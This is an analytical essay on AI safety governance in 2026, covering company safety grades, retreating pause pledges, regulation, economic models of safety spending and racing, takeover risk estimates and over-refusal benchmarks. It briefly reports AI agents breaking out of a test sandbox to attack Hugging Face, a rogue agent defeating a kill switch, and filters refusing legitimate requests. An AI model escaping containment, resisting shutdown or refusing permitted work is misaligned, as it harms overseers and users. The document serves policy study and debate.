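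These clauses are easiest to defend when the risk is misuse. Suppose Heron's filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filter stops only 90%. Criminals will switch to the rival, so Heron's stricter filter now prevents less harm but still annoys honest users. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the developer could weaken Heron's filter until it stops 91%. Nine times as many dangerous requests would then get through, though many of the people making them could already have got the same help elsewhere.

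The defence is much weaker for loss of control. If Heron might escape from its developer's machines, a rival's carelessness doesn't make that escape less harmful, and two uncontrolled models are probably worse than one. A clause that lowers every kind of safeguard when a competitor misbehaves therefore applies an argument about criminal misuse to accidents, where it mostly fails.

### The AI Safety Index

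The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that called for a six-month halt in 2023, grades developers twice a year. For its Summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The reviewers could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
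|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

All nine companies did badly on existential safety, which covers their plans for preventing AI from destroying or permanently disempowering humanity, including their research and internal monitoring. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold. They thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

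Small differences in the letter grades mean little. A C+ requires 2.3 points on the American grading scale, so OpenAI fell 0.02 short of keeping its winter grade. xAI was 0.05 short of a D-. The institute doesn't publish individual reviewers' grades, so outsiders can't tell whether the panel agreed or one harsh reviewer made the difference. The two-point gap between Anthropic and xAI is much harder to dismiss.

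Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. They include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and David Krueger, who founded an organisation concerned with AI risk. The indicators also favour companies that cooperate with the institute. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need.

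These objections matter most for the overall grades. The finding about pause pledges depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new documents. Anthropic's show a clear retreat. But the Index predates the break-in at Hugging Face and the companies' responses to it. For example, the institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely, and OpenAI now does this for GPT-6 Astra and similar models.

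### A former insider's criticism

David Robinson, the former employee who compared AI companies unfavourably with the nuclear industry, helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He doesn't think better rules would be enough. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes him as wanting to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and to discuss culture.

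Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* mainly criticizes the habit of fixing problems after release, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, and traces it to "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. The approach works reasonably well for a chatbot that gives bad advice, because the company can correct it the following week, but badly if the first serious failure is irreversible. One of the article's examples is an incident, reported by Tom's Hardware, in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

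Robinson's criticism shows that frameworks in general are limited because they mostly control a few big decisions, such as whether to release a model. OpenAI's agents, however, attacked Hugging Face during a routine test. Preventing the attack would have required someone to secure the sandbox and watch the agents as part of everyday work. Robinson wants AI companies to hire people who have done such work in other dangerous industries. Before anyone builds much more capable systems, he also wants new science that can show whether models will behave safely when nobody is watching.

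OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It has done both, but the reply doesn't address Robinson's complaint that the company waits for problems to appear. Robinson is only one former employee, and other staff may see the culture differently. But outsiders depend on accounts like his, because few can watch how a developer works. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which makes it riskier for former staff to speak candidly.

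### What the law can compel

In December 2026, the law can punish developers for some broken safety promises, but the penalties vary enormously.

| Measure | Status | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model, report incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
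| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed in September 2026 | Internal controls, outside auditors | None |

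In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned revenue equal to California's maximum fine roughly every 16 minutes. A fine that size wouldn't deter a developer from releasing a model even one day early, though the bad publicity might. For a company earning at that rate all year, an EU fine of 3% of annual revenue would be close to $1 billion. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. But the Act mainly concerns models offered in Europe, so it gives regulators much less power over a model that a developer uses only internally.

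Another weakness of SB 53 is that it mostly holds companies to their own promises, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little. A developer must follow its published framework, but it can revise the framework if it publishes the changes and its reasons. Developers can also make public promises separate from the ones California can enforce. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he regards only the latter as the company's real policy. Still, the law turned some voluntary practices into legal duties, including publishing a framework.

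The Accord, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed, isn't legally enforceable, so a company that decides a promise has become too expensive can stop keeping it. Ignoring the Accord could still embarrass a company, and the agreement puts auditors and internal controls on the agenda of companies that had shown little interest in them.

The strongest American intervention of the year used a power that Congress hadn't designed for AI safety. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it within days, under an export-control directive that cited national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's latest Sol model. The government can therefore stop a model quickly, but it has no published standard that developers could use to determine beforehand which models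 it will stop and how to make them acceptable.

### Were the old pledges badly designed?

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) defended its rewrite by saying that the early thresholds hadn't worked as planned. It said the science of testing wasn't advanced enough to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so models could go a long time without being shown to be either dangerous or safe. It added that one company might be unable to provide some of the strongest protections, such as security against the best-equipped states, and that governments had helped less than it had hoped.

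Anthropic is right that a threshold that seemed precise in 2023 could turn out to measure the wrong thing, and that following it anyway could stop a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. But a rule can stay strict even when the tests are uncertain. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 its ASL-3 protections because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. It could have kept a binding promise to apply protections in such cases while replacing the bad thresholds with better ones.

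The argument that some safeguards are unattainable is less convincing. If a model was dangerous enough to need a protection nobody could build, the original pledge required the developer to stop. That would have been extremely expensive, but a pledge to pause isn't worth much if it lapses whenever pausing is expensive.

### Would a pause help only the careless?

Anthropic's other defence is that a responsible developer that stops alone may make the world less safe. Its competitors would continue, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose influence and access to the best models for safety research. This is a serious argument, especially against a pause with no end date, because a developer that is no longer at the frontier can't demonstrate better methods there.

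However, every developer can make this argument about the others. When Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind expressed support for slowing or pausing in 2026, each wanted other well-resourced companies to stop at the same time, under conditions everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute observed that none had committed to moving first, and that nobody had defined what would start or end a pause. If each waits for the others, none will stop, even if they all want to.

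The argument also depends on the length of the pause and the size of the lead. Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI also held back a model while others continued. Both companies remained competitive, which shows that a company can exercise some restraint alone. The risk of losing the lead is therefore a reason to limit the length of a solitary pause, but not to reject every one. A company could promise in advance to accept a delay of a few months even if it wouldn't promise an indefinite halt.

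### The Race to the Top

Amodei's broader answer is that good practice can spread without compulsion, through competition for recruits and in other ways. In his second pacing essay, he adds that companies can adopt safety techniques a rival has published, and that published analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. He says customers and the press sometimes exert similar pressure, and compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand, in which many separate choices produce a result that nobody organised.

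Safety frameworks are the best evidence for this theory. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. GovAI adds that such frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic's voluntary policy therefore helped create duties for many other companies. Governments were also asking developers for safety policies in late 2023, so Anthropic was not solely responsible, but it did show that a commercial developer could have such a policy and keep growing.

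The same imitation can spread weaker practices. In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a clause similar to Anthropic's existing exception for reckless competitors. Nobody has shown that OpenAI copied it, but a company that wants to loosen its rules can point to a respected rival that has done the same. By mid-2026, all four leading American developers in the Index had weakened their pledges to pause.

Recruits, customers and journalists also reward only what they can see. An engineer choosing between two job offers can compare the companies' published frameworks but not how well they secure their model weights. Recruits' stated reasons may also be unreliable. thezvi suspects that some candidates praise a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about why they were turned down. Customers have little reason to reward work that protects strangers.

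Some companies barely compete on safety. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the Index, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. If the worst harm could come from any developer with a powerful enough model, better practice at the highest-ranked companies helps less than the average grade suggests. Amodei also acknowledges that leading gives Anthropic more influence but accelerates the field. In a footnote, he concedes that the Race to the Top works to some extent even when Anthropic is behind, so it doesn't require Anthropic to be first.

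He no longer relies on self-regulation alone. thezvi quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Karpf, who starts out more sceptical, reaches the same conclusion. He argues that technology tends to follow money, and that regulation can change which uses of technology are profitable.

### What Amodei asks legislators to do

In June, Amodei wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November proposals for risk assessments, outside tests and a government power to block training or release would remove much of the company's discretion. They cover models that only the developer's staff use, since a model can escape or be stolen before release. Amodei also wants a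 defined administrative process for blocking a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, compares the proposed embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work on site at the banks they supervise. He also describes the power to block training as close to a licensing system, because an agency could stop a model even without an imminent danger. In September Amodei had considered slowing frontier development either by limiting the computing power used to make models more capable or by blocking models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities. He now prefers the second, because it gives developers a reason to improve safety instead of only slowing everyone down.

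Amodei wants the waiting period for new models to act as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human involvement. Anthropic might later extend its own 14-day waiting period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI objects that even the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require would let AI progress accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

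A regulator would remove the conflict of interest, but it would still have trouble measuring how dangerous a model is. Anthropic gave up its binding thresholds partly because tests couldn't reliably show when a model had crossed them, and a government agency would have to use many of the same tests. In Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, say they expect case-by-case approval to fail because nobody knows how to determine a model's future dangers. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". An agency could require developers to prove that a model is safe, so that the agency wouldn't have to prove that it is dangerous. Mistakes would then do less damage, but the agency would also block many harmless models.

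Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. The draft federal bill the company circulated in October would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it. A bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would go further, banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

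OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day as Amodei's, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh points out that they named no role for government and no means of enforcement. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. To become law, the bill will need either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trump has so far preferred to let the companies regulate themselves.

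## How much safety effort the risk would justify

A company setting its safety budget and a legislator writing a rule both have to decide whether another billion dollars of safety work is worth it. That depends on how likely a disaster is, how much harm it would do, and how much the money would reduce the danger. Public arguments are mostly about the likelihood, but how much the money would help can matter just as much.

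### A simple calculation

Suppose a disaster would do L = $10,000 billion of damage, which is less than a tenth of what the world produces in a year. Its probability is p if nobody does any safety work. Each billion dollars of safety work cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion, so spending s billion leaves a risk of p·e^(−ks). The number k measures how effective the work is. At k = 0.5, each extra billion removes about 39% of whatever risk is left. The total cost is the spending plus the expected damage:

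cost = s + p·e^(−ks)·L

More spending is worthwhile as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected damage. The cost is therefore lowest at

s* = ln(kpL)/k

where ln is the natural logarithm. If kpL is 1 or less, even the first dollar prevents no more than a dollar of damage, and the best amount is zero. The numbers in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Risk without safety work (p) | Effectiveness (k) | Best spending (s*) | Risk that remains |
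|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | $7.8 billion | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.5 | $12.4 billion | 0.02% |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | nothing | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.01 | nothing | 1% |
| 1% | 0.027 | $36.8 billion | 0.37% |
| 1% | 5 | $1.2 billion | 0.002% |

Someone who thinks the risk is tiny would spend nothing on safety, and so would someone who thinks the risk is serious but that safety work hardly helps. So you can't tell from a small safety budget what a company believes about the danger. The second person would probably prefer not to build the system at all, but the formula leaves out that option.

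The best budget for safety work is largest when the work is only moderately effective. If it is very effective, a little over a billion dollars removes nearly all the risk, and if it is almost useless, the money is better spent elsewhere. Raising the risk tenfold, from 1% to 10%, adds only $4.6 billion to the best budget, because most of the benefit comes from the early spending.

The zeros in the table depend on the size of the disaster. If everyone died, the loss would be far more than $10,000 billion. If it were a thousand times larger, a 0.01% risk would justify spending $12.4 billion. A 1% risk would justify about $690 billion even at k = 0.01, where each billion dollars spent removes only 1% of the remaining risk.

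The weakest assumption is that each additional billion spent on safety is as effective as the one before. Researchers might instead need a breakthrough that more money can't speed up, or they might run out of useful ways to spend it.

### Jones's estimate for the worst case

The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes a fuller calculation, for a disaster that kills everyone, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) to limit the deaths. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

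Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that few people think 4% was exactly the right amount. Staying at home was also a dependable way to avoid infection, but nobody has an equally dependable way to avoid losing control of AI.

His main argument doesn't depend on the comparison. When US agencies write safety rules, they value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. People could spread the payment over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives, at 5–10% of income a year. They should pay less if the money removes only part of the risk.

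In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. After ten years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and the danger is over. The person cares only about their own life. If x is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

x/(1 − x) = η · δ · V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and V is the value of the rest of the person's life, measured in years of consumption. Jones first tries the cautious values η = 0.01, δ = 1% and V = 180. Multiplying these gives 1.8%, the share of income that even a selfish person would give up to reduce the risk.

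The baseline of Jones's full model assumes that the risk is 1%, that safety work could remove at most half of it, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which still leaves a risk of 0.67%. Jones also varies the assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Best spending per year (share of GDP) |
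|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Safety work could remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Since nobody knows the right values, Jones ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random, with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, mostly where the risk was low and safety work was ineffective. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of simulations in which the best level was zero fell to 13%.

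One percent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion, more than 20 times Anthropic's total costs in 2025. Jones's figures are so far above what developers spend that his argument would hold even if they were considerably too high. But his simulations treat every level of effectiveness between 0% and 99% as equally likely, and no data support that choice. If safety work is much less effective than he assumes, a huge budget isn't justified. The field also has perhaps a few thousand researchers, who couldn't use hundreds of billions of dollars next year, though some of the money could pay for security, monitoring, or the income people lose when developers go more slowly.

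Jones is cautious about his figures. He told Gilson (2026), who wrote about his work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

His calculation assumes that someone will build advanced AI anyway. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) summarises his work on whether to build it at all, supposing it would raise economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. People who value each doubling of their income equally would accept a 33% risk of death. For people who gain less from additional wealth once they are rich, the limit falls to 2% or lower. It rises again to about 25% if AI also halves death rates, because a person who would otherwise die of cancer has less to lose. This reasoning resembles Bostrom's argument about the lives lost to delay. The two results are compatible, since people who accept a large risk for the sake of a cure still have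 good reason to spend money on reducing it.

### What a company leaves out

Jones calculates how much a whole society should spend. A developer that cares only about profit would spend less, because much of the damage would fall on other people, which economists call an externality.

If the risk is again 1% and k = 0.5, but the company would bear only 5% of the loss, it acts as if the disaster would cost $500 billion. Its best safety budget then falls from $7.8 billion to $1.8 billion. This saves the company $6 billion, but the remaining risk rises from 0.02% to 0.4%, and the expected damage rises from $2 billion to $40 billion.

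The threat of lawsuits could make the company count more of the damage, but only up to what the company is worth. For Anthropic, worth about $1.5 trillion, that limit is 15% of the loss in the example and 0.015% of a loss a thousand times larger. Executives also care about their own lives and their families, which these dollar figures don't measure. But an executive who believes that a rival would be more reckless may conclude that building faster is the best way to protect them.

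Safety research also has a positive externality. If the developer of our imaginary model Heron finds a better way to detect deception and publishes it, every other developer can use it for free. That is good for the world, but it gives each company a reason to let others pay for the research.

However, many of AI's benefits also go to outsiders. If Heron helped cure a disease, patients would probably gain far more than its developer earned, so the developer might undervalue speed as well as safety. The externality argument is strongest for precautions that cause little delay, such as protecting the weights, because outsiders lose few of these benefits. Judging a long pause requires comparing the lives it might save with the lives that might be lost by delaying AI's benefits.

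Jones thinks the externalities are huge, and asks whether governments should tax the chips that train AI and use the money for safety research. The tax would pay for research that no company has enough reason to fund. But it wouldn't make a careless developer more careful, because careful and careless developers would pay the same tax on each chip. Rules about safeguards, or fines large enough to deter carelessness, would address that problem more directly.

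### Too many filters and too little prevention

Safety measures can also harm users, for example when a filter refuses a legitimate request. Suppose that without filters, criminals would use Heron to do $4 billion of ordinary damage, such as fraud. Spending v billion on filters reduces this damage to 4·e^(−v), but each billion also leads to refusals that cost honest users $1 billion. The total cost to society is

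2v + 4·e^(−v)

which is lowest when the developer spends about $0.7 billion.

The developer sees different costs. Misuse leads to scandals, and a customer who leaves for a competitor after a scandal is a loss to the developer but not to society. Suppose misuse without filters would cost the company $10 billion. Most users who get an unnecessary refusal grumble but stay, so the company bears only a quarter of what refusals cost them. Its own cost is

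1.25v + 10·e^(−v)

and is lowest at about $2.1 billion, three times the best amount for society.

If the same company spends $1.8 billion on preventing catastrophes, as in the earlier example, its total safety budget is $3.9 billion. The best total for society would be $8.5 billion, nearly all of it for prevention. The company's overspending on filters makes society about $1.3 billion worse off, far less than the roughly $32 billion society loses from its underspending on prevention.

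Different numbers can reverse the result for filters. If misuse cost the developer only $2 billion and it bore the full cost of refusals, it would spend nothing on filters. A company is most likely to have too many filters and too little prevention when ordinary misuse makes headlines, users rarely leave over refusals, and outsiders can't see how well it protects against catastrophe.

### Racing

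Competition can make developers careless even if they expect to lose everything in a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed this with a model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level q between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus q, and the team with the highest score finishes first. That team's AI works with probability q and otherwise causes a disaster.

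A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that all of them have chosen the same q. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of finishing first rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth q·e to the team, so it gains ε·q·e/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The teams have no reason to change course when the gain equals the loss, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. This happens at q = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is

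1 − µ/(en)

or zero if µ is at least en. More teams mean more danger, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI riskier.

The danger is different if every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team still wins, but its lead over the runner-up limits how cautious it can be. If the lead is Δ, the team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e. This table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ = 1 and e = 0.5.

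| Teams | Chance of disaster if no capabilities are known | Chance of disaster if all capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% |

When two teams compete, how careful they are depends heavily on what they know about their own and each other's capabilities. Teams that know nothing about either can both be completely careful, but a team that sees a rival close behind has to take risks to stay ahead. When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take risks that stronger ones have less need to take. In that case, adding teams can reduce the danger if skill matters enough, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

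Friendlier competition also lowers the risk. In the model, when five teams have no information about anyone's capabilities, lowering the enmity between them (e) from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to zero. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

Today's developers publish test scores and release AI systems every few months, so they know a lot about one another's capabilities. In the model, leads as small as the few months Amodei describes are dangerous. But the model describes a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release many systems and can improve their precautions after an accident. Some safety work also makes products better, so it doesn't slow a company down the way it does in the model.

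The result about information concerns what teams know about capabilities, so it doesn't count against transparency about safety. Developers that could check each other's precautions might be able to agree not to cut them, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make such agreements harder.

### How likely is a disaster?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Most published estimates are in between, but they are often for different events and time periods.

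The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In December 2024 it asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, which came out in September 2026. A quarter of the respondents gave at least 25%.

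Only 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied, and people at frontier developers were probably underrepresented because their companies now publish less. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which describes the 2023 survey, reports that between 41% and 51% of respondents put the risk above 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The 2024 answers about timing were even less consistent. The researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098.

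The choice of respondents can matter more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people arriving at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average of 50.5% when they answered almost the same question. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Portfolio adds that only 3% of the researchers in a separate study of more than 4,000 named existential risk as their main concern. However, a person can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something that is already happening.

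Estimated probabilities are higher for smaller disasters. In a survey of 272 experts reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, the estimated chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause mass casualties or losses of more than $100 billion by 2030 was 21.5%. At that probability and k = 0.5, a $100 billion loss would justify about $4.7 billion of safety work, even though it is a hundredth of the loss in the spending example. The case for spending therefore doesn't depend entirely on the risk of extinction.

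The most discussed recent estimate comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November, he said the risk of an AI takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He put the risk significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed, and thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless they slow down. He was speaking for himself, not the board.

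In lectures the same month, Christiano put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, according to the introduction to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). In 2023 he had put the overall chance at 22% (Longterm Wiki). The 10% from the interview covers only a year, so it is more alarming than it looks beside the 22%.

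According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano changed his mind partly because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and because METR had found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Christiano acknowledged that few people share his view that developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the idea of a government overthrow within months as an outlier view even among people who fear a takeover. Most of them expect such dangers to be a few years away.

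The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said in September that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Spread evenly over the decade, that is about 1% a year, a tenth of Christiano's figure for the coming year. But Christiano's figure is for a takeover, which needn't kill everyone, so the two may disagree less than the comparison suggests.

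Hinton is right that the risk is hard to estimate. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, but AI has never taken over a country, so a forecaster has to combine several guesses. For example, multiplying a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by a 30% chance that it would then take over gives a 10% risk of takeover. If the 30% should have been 3%, the estimate falls to 1%, and no experiment so far can show which figure is right.

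Some of the best evidence is also secret. According to Mother Jones, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for their report, but the company redacted the most important data. Many of the most alarmed forecasters rely on this report and belong to the same small community, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

A good record in forecasting AI progress offers only limited help in predicting whether AI will transform the world, and a takeover is even harder to predict. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it the most. AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is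 a reason to distrust confident predictions that AI will soon stop improving. But Hanania points out in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who correctly predict rapid improvement can still be wrong that AI will transform the world.

The next year will also provide little evidence about who is right. Someone who puts the risk at 10% still sees a 90% chance of no takeover, so a year without one would only slightly favor an estimate of 0.1% over theirs.

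These estimates are too weak to show whether p should be 1% or 10%. But in the spending example, raising p from 1% to 10% increases the best budget only from $7.8 billion to $12.4 billion. Any risk above 0.02% justifies some spending in that example, and most researchers who answered the surveys gave far higher figures. Anyone who thinks the right amount is zero therefore needs a good argument that the risk is much lower than these researchers believe, or that safety work does almost nothing to reduce it.

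## What safety measures cost users and developers

Safety filters sometimes refuse users' legitimate questions, and safety measures use computing power and cause delays for developers. Anthropic's latest published filter against questions about weapons stops far fewer requests than its 2025 version did and needs much less computing power. Other burdens have grown because developers now restrict more subjects and monitor more of what their models do.

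### How researchers measure over-refusal

The usual test for over-refusal is to ask a model harmless questions that sound dangerous and count how many it refuses. XSTest, a 2023 benchmark, has 250 such questions, some with phrases like "kill a process", which means stopping a computer program. It also has 200 unsafe prompts that look similar, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. As *CourtGuard* (2026) explains, these pairs test whether a system recognises intent or merely reacts to keywords. OR-Bench, a later benchmark, has 600 toxic prompts for the same purpose, according to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025).

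Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page reports results from 81 models and lists the benchmark as saturated, which usually means that the best models score too well to be told apart. But crude safety training can still cause over-refusal. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) includes results for a model that researchers had trained to give a fixed refusal. The model refused 23 of XSTest's safe prompts (9.2%) and still answered 48 of the unsafe ones (24.0%).

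Newer tests are harder. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces one set of 580 single prompts and another of longer conversations in which a model has to take the context into account. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 expert-written attempts to get dangerous help from a model, on topics including chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and fraud. According to the benchmark's results page, Scale AI's *Fortress*, each attempt has a harmless counterpart. Each model gets one score for risky answers and another for over-refusal, and lower is better for both.

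### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On 1 December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched an index that combines the two kinds of error into a single number. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) lists five components. Four are versions of public tests: FORTRESS, OR-Bench, CyberSecEval and Iris Safety. The company wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether common tricks get around a model's refusals.

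The score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. Refusing harmful requests counts for more because the index concentrates on severe harms. Suppose it made up 70% of the score. If Heron refused 99% of harmful requests but answered only 80% of harmless ones, it would score 93.3. A rival that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 99% of harmless ones would score 92.7. Heron would rank higher even though it refused harmless requests 20 times as often. That may be the right ranking for a company worried about bomb-making, but a chemistry teacher would probably prefer the rival. Anyone choosing a model should therefore look at the two rates separately.

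The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. This makes the scoring less controversial, but many complaints about over-refusal concern unclear cases like these.

Another limit is that the index tests closed models through their developers' own services, but open models without any separate filter. This matches how criminals could use open models, since anyone who downloads one can leave the filter off. However, a hospital that runs an open model behind a good filter will be safer than the model's score suggests.

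Nvidia and Microsoft wrote the index's classification of risks together, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Both companies make AI models, so they have an interest in which risks it includes. But Nvidia's involvement suggests that a company whose chief executive rejects talk of doom can still want to measure whether models refuse dangerous requests.

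### Why most blocks can be mistakes

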